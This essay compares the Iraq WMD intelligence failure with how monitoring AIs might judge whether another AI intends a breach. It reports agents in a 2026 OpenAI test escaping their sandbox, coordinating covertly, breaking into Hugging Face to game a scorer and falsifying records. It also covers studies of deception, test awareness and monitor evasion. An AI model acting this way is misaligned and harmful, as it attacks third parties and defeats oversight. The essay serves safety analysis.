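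Every agency agreed that the aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy could be used in centrifuges. Because of this, many analysts treated the tubes as evidence of intent, although they were poorly suited to centrifuges. Iraq would have needed between 10,000 and 14,000 centrifuges of this size to make one bomb a year, but it was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, more than any country seeking the bomb had ever run. The intelligence estimate also treated the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of special importance, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a less precise version. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which dissented, noticed that Iraq had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret.

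The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed with the majority that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, because of Iraq's other purchases, its treatment of former nuclear scientists and reports that it was seeking African uranium. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The phrase "most agencies" therefore covered two arguments, and each side rejected the main evidence for the other's. The uranium reports later turned out to rest on forged documents, one of which referred to 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday when it was a Friday. American officials had the documents for months without checking them, and the IAEA spotted the forgery at once.

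### Curveball

The claim that Iraq made biological agents in mobile laboratories came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused to let the Americans do so. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him. The branch that handled the reports did nothing to check whether he was truthful, because it thought its job was to pass them on and the analysts' job was to judge him.

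There were warnings about Curveball. A defence official who met him in May 2000 found him apparently hung over and speaking excellent English, although the foreign service had claimed he spoke none. In 2002 another service reported some of his behaviour was typical of people it would normally regard as fabricators. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile laboratories used, but analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq had built the wall to deceive satellites. They trusted him because his reports were detailed and technically sound, which shows that he understood the technology but not that he had seen it in use.

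Three other sources each provided one report that seemed to confirm the story. One of them recanted after the invasion. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice in May 2002 calling him a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his original report, so it went into the October estimate and into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the Security Council in February 2003. Intelligence services in different countries also exchanged conclusions without naming their sources, so one service could mistake another's repetition of the same man's story for separate confirmation.

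By December 2002 officers in the CIA's operations branch were arguing that Curveball was unreliable, but the analysts who believed him won the argument. One division chief recalled warning the agency's deputy director shortly before Powell's speech, but the deputy director did not remember any such conversation. Powell, who was trying to remove doubtful material from the speech, never heard that Curveball's reliability was in dispute. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

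### When finding nothing counted as proof

In many cases, including that of Curveball's wall, analysts explained away contrary evidence as Iraqi deception. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called it a cover story. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, but officers tended to dismiss their reports as disinformation. In a memorandum to a senior official, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches" indicated that the mobile laboratories were well hidden, without considering that they might not exist.

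The theory that Iraq was hiding weapons had become impossible to disprove, which is an error of logic as well as of attitude. If finding a weapon would make someone more confident that weapons exist, a failed search has to make them at least slightly less confident. Suppose the probability of hidden weapons is 80% before a search, and the search would find them 40% of the time if they existed. After a failed search, the probability drops to about 71%. If Iraq hid weapons so well that a search would find them only 10% of the time, the probability drops to about 78%. Skilled concealment makes a failed search less informative, but it can't make the failure evidence that weapons exist.

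Over twelve years the American agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. Chilcot found that in Britain neither the intelligence committee nor the ministers and officials it advised had examined the idea. The commission doubts that considering it would have led analysts to the right answer, but their readers would at least have learned that another answer was possible.

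### Caveats lost on the way up

Some doubts were written down but did not get through to readers. The agencies acknowledged on page 13 of the estimate that they knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War, but by then the estimate had twice stated that Iraq was restarting it. The estimate also describes Curveball as "credible", by which the analysts apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible. The president's short daily briefings had even less room to explain doubts. The commission found that they sometimes had alarming headlines that the text did not support, and that a steady flow of briefings on one subject looked like growing evidence even when it all came from the same source.

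Three days after the classified estimate, the government published an unclassified version. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* found the key judgements almost identical, but there were some important differences. An appendix from the Australian Parliament marks the words that the public did not see. The classified text opens with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the public text stated this as fact. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the public paper also claimed that all intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau had agreed that Saddam wanted them, but it did not think the evidence showed a serious programme to get them.

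The British government had issued its own dossier that September. Butler concluded that the dossier left out the underlying assessments' warnings about thin sources, and so made the intelligence seem fuller and firmer than it was.

People still disagree about whether politics corrupted the analysis. The WMD Commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence and concluded that they believed what they told the president. Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, thought it was no coincidence that every analytical error pointed in the same direction. A shared assumption would also push errors in one direction, so that pattern is weak evidence of pressure. But officials can notice which answer is unwelcome without being given an order. An Energy Department analyst who denied any pressure also told the commission that his department "didn't want to come out before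 the war" and say that Iraq had no programme.

### How an innocent party can look guilty

According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam aimed to end the UN's economic sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons afterwards. Ending sanctions meant persuading the world that he had disarmed, but he also wanted his enemies to think he might not have. The Arms Control Association, citing testimony by Charles Duelfer, who led the search, reports that Saddam believed chemical weapons had saved Iraq from defeat in its war with Iran, and that his chemical and biological weapons had deterred the Americans from overthrowing him in 1991. An inspection that cleared Iraq would also have revealed its weakness to Iran, and RFE/RL, also reporting Duelfer's testimony, gives deterring Iran as the main purpose of the ambiguity.

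Many Iraqi officers were unsure whether the weapons existed. Saddam's generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that there were none, and some commanders apparently still believed Iraq had a hidden reserve. Officers could therefore have sincerely told spies, or said on intercepted calls, that Iraq was armed.

Another explanation for the obstruction of inspectors in the late 1990s is that Saddam feared for his life. The inspectors investigated organisations that might be concealing weapons, and those organisations also protected him from coups and assassins. American analysts had noticed this motive and expected Iraq to block inspections that threatened either its security services or its banned materials, but they still counted the obstruction as evidence of weapons. This explanation is compatible with the previous one, and neither requires Iraq to have had weapons.

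Iraq's disclosures counted against it even when they were true. It had secretly destroyed its stockpiles in 1991 and kept poor records of the destruction, so it could not later prove that they were gone. When Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, Iraq released a large number of documents that it had been hiding. These confirmed the inspectors' belief that Iraq concealed things and made its statements less credible. The specifications for the tubes looked suspiciously precise because engineers on the rocket project, who feared their boss, had tightened them, partly in the hope of improving accuracy and partly to look effective.

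Iraq did not have the weapons of mass destruction it was accused of having, but it had obstructed inspectors, concealed banned materials and built missiles that exceeded the permitted range. After Duelfer's report, President Bush defended the invasion by pointing to Saddam's continuing intent to produce weapons. Duelfer thought Saddam probably meant to restart production once sanctions ended, but his team found no written plan to do so. If Saddam was waiting for sanctions to end, that was a reason to keep the sanctions, or at least the inspectors, in place.

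An AI could end up in any of these positions. It might delete a forbidden copy of itself without a witness and then be unable to show that the copy is gone. It might let rival AIs believe it has defences it lacks. It might refuse an audit because the records contain its owner's trade secrets. In each case, a protective AI that asks only whether the suspect is hiding something would correctly answer yes but wrongly conclude that the suspect is rogue.

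### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The Security Council strongly condemned the raid, with American support, according to an essay in The American Interest. Defenders argue that the raid kept Iraq from having a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that the reactor was badly suited to making bomb material, that French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it, and that the attack made Saddam more determined to get a bomb.

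The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to test these claims in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She concluded that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, and that within a decade Iraq was close to a nuclear capability. The WMD Commission dates Iraq's formal pursuit of uranium enrichment to soon after the war with Iran began in 1980, which makes it harder to give the raid all the credit or all the blame. It seems clear that the later programme was much harder to detect. American analysts misjudged it badly in 1990, and the programme ended only after a war, intrusive inspections and sanctions.

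Syria's reactor at Al Kibar looks more like a success. Israel bombed it in September 2007, and Syria cleared the site, denied that the building had been a reactor and never rebuilt it. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. In 2025, after the fall of the Assad government, the agency reported uranium particles at a related location. Islamic State later captured the area around Al Kibar, which strengthens the case for having destroyed the reactor early.

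Even in the Syrian case, the evidence of intent to build weapons was weaker than the evidence of a reactor. President Bush wrote in his memoirs that the CIA had high confidence that Syria was building a reactor but low confidence that it had a weapons programme, because nobody had found the plant needed to extract plutonium from the fuel. After Iraq, Bush was unwilling to attack on that basis and turned down Israel's request that he do so. Israel bombed the reactor itself and kept quiet about it, which let Syria avoid retaliating without losing face.

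### Iran since 2025

Iran's uranium enrichment was undisputed. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran held about 440 kilograms at 60% purity, far above what power stations need and close to weapons grade. The disagreement was over whether Iran intended to build a weapon. In March 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence told Congress that US intelligence agencies did not think Iran was building one or that its Supreme Leader had restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Israel, which claimed newer intelligence, attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in 2026.

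Estimates of the damage from the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites differed widely. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a leaked preliminary assessment that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. The strikes also led Iran to suspend cooperation with the IAEA's inspectors, who had been the best source of information about the program. By November 2025 the IAEA reported that it could no longer verify what had happened to the enriched uranium.

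Inspections in Iraq ended in 1998, and American and British bombing followed within days. One American policymaker described the intelligence agencies after that as "running on fumes". A strike that leaves the target in place can therefore make the next decision harder, because the attacker has to judge a more hostile party with less evidence.

### The Rhineland and the cost of waiting

On 7 March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, the region bordering France that two treaties required Germany to keep free of soldiers. Only about three battalions crossed to the western side of the river. The French general staff counted police and paramilitaries as soldiers and estimated a force many times larger than the real one. France did not want to act without Britain, where many people thought Germany was reclaiming its own territory, and neither country used force. Hitler reportedly admitted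 later that he would have had to withdraw if the French had marched in.

France's decision to wait in 1936 did great harm. Germany fortified the border, which made it harder for France to help its allies in the east, and Hitler concluded that he could take further risks. Some historians doubt that a French advance would have ended his rule or prevented a later war, and it could have rallied Germans behind him. Even so, France would have lost far less by trying to stop him in 1936 than in 1940.

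The case supports prompt action, but it supports preventive war less than people often assume. Germany had openly broken its treaties, so a French response would have been enforcement. France had to decide only whether an undisputed breach mattered, not what Hitler intended. France and the United States both overestimated their opponents, but the error led France to do too little in this case and the United States to do too much in Iraq.

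### What the record cannot show

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, is one of the few systematic studies of attacks on nuclear programmes. It covers every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, from Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War to Osirak and the bombing of Iraq in the 1990s. States were more likely to attack, or consider it, when they had already fought the other country, when its government was highly autocratic and when the two had very different foreign policies.

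These results show who gets attacked, but not whether the attacks were necessary. Hostility and past conflict are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but an attacker is also most likely to believe the worst about a hostile country it has fought before. Including attacks that governments considered and then abandoned was a good choice, since a list of actual strikes would leave out every country that a rival decided not to attack. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not. China tested a bomb in 1964 and has never used one in war.

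If a state destroys a weapons plant and no attack follows, outside observers cannot tell whether the strike saved thousands of lives or there was never any danger. But a missed threat becomes obvious when the attack comes. Governments are therefore likely to draw lopsided lessons from experience, with vivid memories of waiting too long and few of striking an innocent target. In 1998 American missiles destroyed the Al Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which the United States suspected of links to chemical weapons largely because of a soil sample. The evidence is still disputed, and no search like the one in Iraq has settled it.

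It is just as hard to see when peaceful prevention has worked. The search team found that Saddam destroyed his weapons in 1991 because the inspections were more thorough than he had expected and the sanctions threatened his rule. Inspections and sanctions had largely worked, but the intelligence agencies took the absence of weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them.

A suspended AI, unlike a bombed factory, can still be examined, so a protective AI that checked each of its suspicions afterwards could learn how often it was wrong.

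### Which errors could AIs repeat?

A monitoring system could make most of the analytical mistakes that people made over Iraq, and make them faster and in many more cases.

| Error | In the Iraq case | When AIs judge AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Overcorrecting after a miss | The surprise of 1991 made analysts assume hidden weapons | Developers retrain a monitor after an escape, and it sees escapes everywhere |
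| Reading ability as intent | The tubes could serve in centrifuges | A suspect can write software that breaks into networks, as any good security tester can |
| Counting one source several times | Curveball's story seemed to have independent support | Ten monitors built on the same model agree, and humans count ten opinions |
| Treating missing evidence as guilt | Failed searches meant good hiding places | The monitor reads clean logs as tampered logs |
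| Confusing more watching with more activity | Extra satellite pictures looked like extra work at the depots | The monitor checks a suspect more often and reports a rise in alarms |
| Losing uncertainty between stages | Each assessment inherited a conclusion without its doubts | One AI passes on a verdict without its probability, and the next treats it as fact |
| Agreeing for incompatible reasons | The CIA relied on the tubes, and the Energy Department rejected them | A panel votes on whether the suspect is rogue and never compares its reasons |
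| Keeping discredited evidence | The fabricator's report stayed in circulation | A false record stays in a shared database or in training data |

AIs could avoid some of these mistakes more easily than an intelligence service can. A monitor can attach a probability and a list of sources to every claim, and software can remove a withdrawn report from every later assessment that used it. Telling whether sources are independent is harder, since two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same data.

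Other causes of the failure were specific to human institutions. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency rewarded officers more for the number of informants they recruited than for the informants' quality. The foreign intelligence service that handled Curveball privately doubted him but warned that it would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment. When the CIA began to question him, a Defense Intelligence Agency official answered that the CIA was "up to their old tricks". Iraqi officials lied to their superiors because telling Saddam the truth was dangerous. An AI has no pension or promotion to protect, and it doesn't need to have a rival department.

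Protective AIs may still tell their superiors what they want to hear, though. Developers train many AIs by rewarding answers that people approve of, which can teach a model to agree with whoever is asking. Controllers who had already announced that a suspect was dangerous would be poor judges of a protective AI's report on it, because rewarding the AI for agreeing with them would make its later reports less informative.

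## What counts as evidence that an AI intends a breach

A protective AI that suspects another AI of planning a breach needs to know whether the suspect has the ability, opportunity and intent to carry it out. Skill tests give evidence of ability. Evidence of opportunity comes from what the suspect can reach, such as networks, passwords and shared services, and from how closely anyone is watching it. Evidence of intent indicates what the suspect would do with that ability and opportunity. American analysts confused ability with intent over Iraq's aluminium tubes, and a protective AI could easily do the same.

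Opportunity is the easiest of these to change. An operator who finds an unguarded route to the internet can close it without working out what any AI wanted. Intent distinguishes a rogue AI from a capable but poorly guarded one, and it is by far the hardest to establish.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them left one another messages on a server that supplied them with software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

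*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of why the agents acted as they did. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained improperly, so they looked for a way to fool it. They hoped that private data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

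Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. An AI produced these counts, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check them closely. The agents were mistaken about the scorer, because OpenAI did not check how they had obtained the flag. They could have submitted the calculated one and passed.

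Other observers saw the same attack and read its purpose differently.

| Observer | Evidence | Conclusion about the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), 16 July | Its own logs, with more than 17,000 recorded events | A campaign by an autonomous attacker running on an unknown model |
| Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* | The logs, plus the knowledge that the agents came from an OpenAI test | An attempt to cheat on the test, whose solutions Hugging Face might host |
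| OpenAI, in its technical report | Its records of training, testing and network activity | An attempt to cheat by finding solutions online |
| Wijk and colleagues | Transcripts with reasoning, and the message board | Mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked |

Cotra herself had expected the agents to be after the answers, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). The last two rows differ partly in emphasis, since most agents had both motives, but the difference still matters for predicting what the agents would do next. An agent that wants the answers has no reason to continue once it has them, and these agents already had them. They were trying to deceive the system that checked their work, which should worry a protective AI more. However, a sentence telling them how the scorer worked might have removed that motive.

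An observer with only the evidence in the first row would have misjudged whom to strike. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and thought the model behind it might be a hosted one that someone had tricked into misbehaving, or an open one with no restrictions. The attack reached Hugging Face partly through a server the agents had hijacked from a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and through accounts whose passwords had leaked. A protective AI that struck back at the apparent source would have hit innocent people. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

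Hugging Face separated "genuine impact from decoy activity" in its logs, which suggests the attacker was trying to mislead investigators. But the transcripts contain only rare and weak reasoning about escaping human notice, and some of the apparent decoy activity may have been agents repeating one another's experiments.

### Whose intent?

Saying that a person intends to break a contract usually means that they have settled on a plan. One instance of a model can also have a plan, and it often writes it down. But other instances of the same model may act differently. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. One refused because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but declined to take a step that could have deleted Hugging Face's servers.

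The instructions matter even more than the instance. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of a commercial product. If the rate were 5% with a bare prompt and 0.05% with the product's setup, the same weights would produce 500 break-ins in 10,000 runs with the first and 5 with the second. It makes little sense to ask whether such a model "intends" to break in without specifying the conditions.

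A protective AI would do better to ask how often a model knowingly commits a breach in the conditions it will actually meet. Counting only knowing breaches excludes accidents and misread instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were committing a breach. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one of them reasoned. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Criminal law similarly distinguishes wanting to cause harm from knowingly doing something forbidden for another reason. The agents showed little sign of wanting to harm Hugging Face.

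The agents also planned partly as a group. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest. Many could not explain how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and just hoped to find something worth sharing. Someone who read a single transcript might have seen only an agent going along with its peers.

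An accident showed roughly what a strike on the leaders would have achieved. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why. The attack on Hugging Face faded, but by the next day the remaining agents had resumed attacking OpenAI's package server and gained administrator control of it.

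### Is "rogue" the right word?

Several commentators think the word "rogue" is misleading. Techdirt calls it clickbait anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor, takes a similar view in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* also agrees, and complains of "breathless headlines". Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

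On the other side, Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the incident the clearest warning so far that AI is nearing a level at which it may become catastrophically dangerous. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that may be the last.

The critics are right that people created the conditions, with impossible tasks, a shared server and alarms that nobody acted on, and that the agents were pursuing a goal people had given them. But a protective AI has to care whether an AI will knowingly break rules to reach its goal, wherever the goal came from, and these agents did. The transcripts give much weaker support for a plan to escape human authority altogether, which is what many people take "rogue" to mean. A guard did not have to settle that question to freeze the agents on 11 July, because they were already committing a breach.

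Three other incidents of 2026 all look from outside like an AI attacking strangers, but the label fits some better than others. During tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute found that an agent had invented several people and used them to persuade a real volunteer to accept malicious code in a public software project. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also considered adopting a new identity. This is stronger evidence of intent to deceive people than anything in the Hugging Face transcripts. By contrast, a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) said that in a case involving Anthropic's models, the agents had done exactly what humans told them to do. On the day the institute published its findings, OpenAI disclosed yet another case of its models hacking companies, according to Transformer's *What the latest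 rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

### Past conduct

The July break-in by agents at OpenAI followed two months of escalating behavior. According to OpenAI's report, on 12 May an agent in training could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet. On 26 June agents in a run of ExploitGym took administrator control of the server. A security tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the alarm to the test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

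Agent activity brought the server down on 4 July. Staff then found evidence of the takeover, rebuilt the server and closed the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents found another way out.

The record predicted the break-in quite well, but people misread it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. Someone responding to a network traffic alarm checks whether an intruder has got in, not whether the company's own model has learned to ignore its limits.

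OpenAI later used AI to review the reasoning in past training runs. In one run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have had, rose sharply. A guard that counted only incidents would have missed the change. Agents also tried to probe systems outside their task more often as training went on, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, assigned to recreate a software library without seeing the original, got into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and was rewarded.

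A record of bad conduct is evidence about an agent's training as well as the agent itself, so it should raise suspicion of other models from the same training process. A clean record is weaker evidence, because an AI may never have met a situation that tempted it. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent might behave perfectly on solvable tasks and misbehave only when it first receives an impossible one.

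Outsiders often have no record of an AI's past conduct to consult. Some OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and Techdirt reports that the company seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. The agents also opened an account whose name looked identical to the administrator's, with one letter replaced by a Cyrillic lookalike. Anyone checking the wiki's history might have blamed the administrator for the agents' actions.

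### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the agents in the July attack were frank in theirs. They discussed how to fool the scorer and acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the agents may never have learned to expect a scorer to read their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train models on it.

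*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (OpenAI, 2025) tested how much a model's written reasoning helps in detecting cheating on programming tasks. An AI monitor that could read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the model's actions. When the researchers then penalised the model in training for thinking about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers who penalise suspicious reasoning can therefore lose their best evidence of a model's intentions.

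Reasoning can also leave things out without any such training. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. An admission in an AI's reasoning is thus fairly strong evidence of what that instance meant to do, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it didn't intend a breach. This evidence may also be getting worse, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

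Some reasoning is honest and still hard to follow. The agents at OpenAI wrote in compressed jargon, and the investigators could not work out what some phrases meant. Their automated scans produced both false positives and missed cases. One scan for agents that had considered telling humans about the misconduct flagged ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Another scan, for agents that had falsified the record of their own actions, found 96 but missed the agent that had founded the message board. A strict scan found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around half. A protective AI that reports such a figure to humans also has to report the definition it used.

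Agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, which is reassuring, but agents that had learned to keep such thoughts out of their reasoning would have produced the same result. The agents did disguise some of what they did to Hugging Face, for instance by describing malicious code as a diagnostic test.

### Behaviour in tests

A developer can test an AI for bad intent by giving it a chance to misbehave and watching what it does, but the AI may recognise the test. In September 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AIs for deception, and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by withholding information from their users. The training cut the rate of covert acts by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often remarked in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers edited the reasoning to add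 or remove such remarks, the models behaved better with the remarks than without them. The researchers could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

In an experimental training run, the rate at which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. As this awareness grows, good test results become less reassuring, even if the model's conduct stays the same. The true rate could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

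In the Hugging Face case, knowing that they were in a test gave the agents a reason to misbehave, because they wanted the test's reward and thought an examiner was reading their transcripts. A guard that relies on AIs behaving well when they feel observed would have predicted the opposite. Scoring an AI only by its results can produce this kind of behavior, and an AI that has learned to satisfy scorers may treat a protective AI as another scorer.

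In a test, confusion can also look like intent. An agent whose job is to attack software might reasonably think that attacking one more server is part of the exercise. The investigators looked for this and found no agent that had concluded the attack on Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. They needed the transcripts to tell a knowing breach from a misunderstanding.

A protective AI might stage an escape route and see whether a suspect uses it. Knowingly using it would be better evidence of intent than anything the suspect says. A suspect that declines may be honest or may have spotted the trap. The test should resemble the suspect's ordinary work, because a model that would behave well for its customers can misbehave when given an impossible task and a bare prompt. Similarly, OpenAI's figures on the effect of its product instructions leave open whether the instructions made the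 model respect limits in general or only in settings that look like the product.

### Readings of internal states

A probe is a small statistical classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it works, rather than its output. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, then tested them on harder cases, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary conversations caused a false alarm, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. Apollo still concluded that such probes were not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

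The 1% false-alarm rate came from conversations unrelated to deception. It may not hold for an AI that negotiates, writes fiction or tests security, since much of that work involves deception or something close to it. There is also the separate problem of interpreting a 1% error rate when most AIs are honest.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tested several lie detectors on more than 70,000 examples from four open models and found that the detectors systematically missed certain kinds of lie. They did worst where the transcript alone did not reveal whether the model was lying, which is where a guard would most want help. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued that researchers lack good examples for measuring a detector's accuracy. Researchers need cases in which they are sure that a model deceived someone for reasons of its own, but in most examples a researcher told the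 model to deceive.

Lying is also only loosely related to planning a breach. The agents at OpenAI told one another plainly what they were doing, so a deception probe might have flagged them when they falsified their records but not when they broke into Hugging Face. An AI can intend to escape next year without saying anything false now. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which an operator can provide but which Hugging Face, as a victim, could not have had.

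These limits suggest using a probe to decide which AIs to examine more closely. A probe can check thousands of instances with little compute, and unlike a written transcript, its readings do not depend on whether the model writes down its reasoning.

### Reports from other AIs

None of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board told a human. The handful that considered it gave up for mundane reasons. One had found exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task, and others saw no way to contact anyone. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

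A lack of complaints from other AIs is poor evidence that a suspect is safe, because they may have had nowhere to complain. It would be easy to give every agent a channel to a human or a protective AI and mention it in its instructions. That might not have been enough in this case, because many agents wrote that they wanted to help their peers. But some did object. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, another vetoed it as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

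Like any informer, an AI that reports another may be unreliable. It might accuse a rival to get the rival's computing power, or repeat an accusation it read elsewhere. If a protective AI rewards reports, it will receive more false ones. Knowing who sent a report helps only a little. At least 19 agents on the board began to sign their messages cryptographically, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature showed only that the same key had signed an earlier message, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. A report is most useful when it directs the protective AI to something it can inspect for itself, such as a file or a copy on a particular server.

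### A judge that resembles the suspect

No human could have read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

The analysts made ordinary mistakes, such as missing a large part of the data for a chart, and tended to side with whichever agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to look again, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board, meaning the other attackers. The investigators saw no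 sign that either analyst was lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if one had been.

A protective AI built similarly to its suspect could fail in the same way. It might find the suspect's excuses reasonable because it would have made them itself. Mohseni's advice to draw monitors from outside the population they watch applies here, although shared training data can lead even another company's model to judge similarly. To test candidate judges, humans could write transcripts in which an agent breaks the rules for a sympathetic reason, mix them with honest ones, and see how often each judge excuses the breach.

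Different models also cause practical problems. Safety filters obstructed the investigators' analysis, as they had Hugging Face's, because evidence of an attack looks much like an attack. OpenAI had to turn the filters off for the investigators. A protective AI that cannot read the evidence cannot judge it, so someone has to arrange its access before an incident.

### Inspecting an AI and inspecting a state

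In several ways an AI is much easier to inspect than Iraq was, because an operator can save its weights, read its logs and run it again. Nobody could rerun Saddam Hussein's decisions with the threat from Iran removed, but an investigator could replay a suspicious situation with the saved AI a thousand times and change one thing at a time, for example by making the task solvable or removing the message board. The investigator could then measure how often the AI breaches and what triggers it, instead of having to infer its motive.

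The July investigation shows how much of this advantage an operator can lose. The investigators could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. OpenAI could also redact what they published, although they say the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The agreed questions did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is the question about intent that a protective AI most needs to answer. The Decoder reports that METR wants such inquiries to cover both questions, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. A suspected AI would have to stay frozen for that long, and deleting it would end the inquiry.

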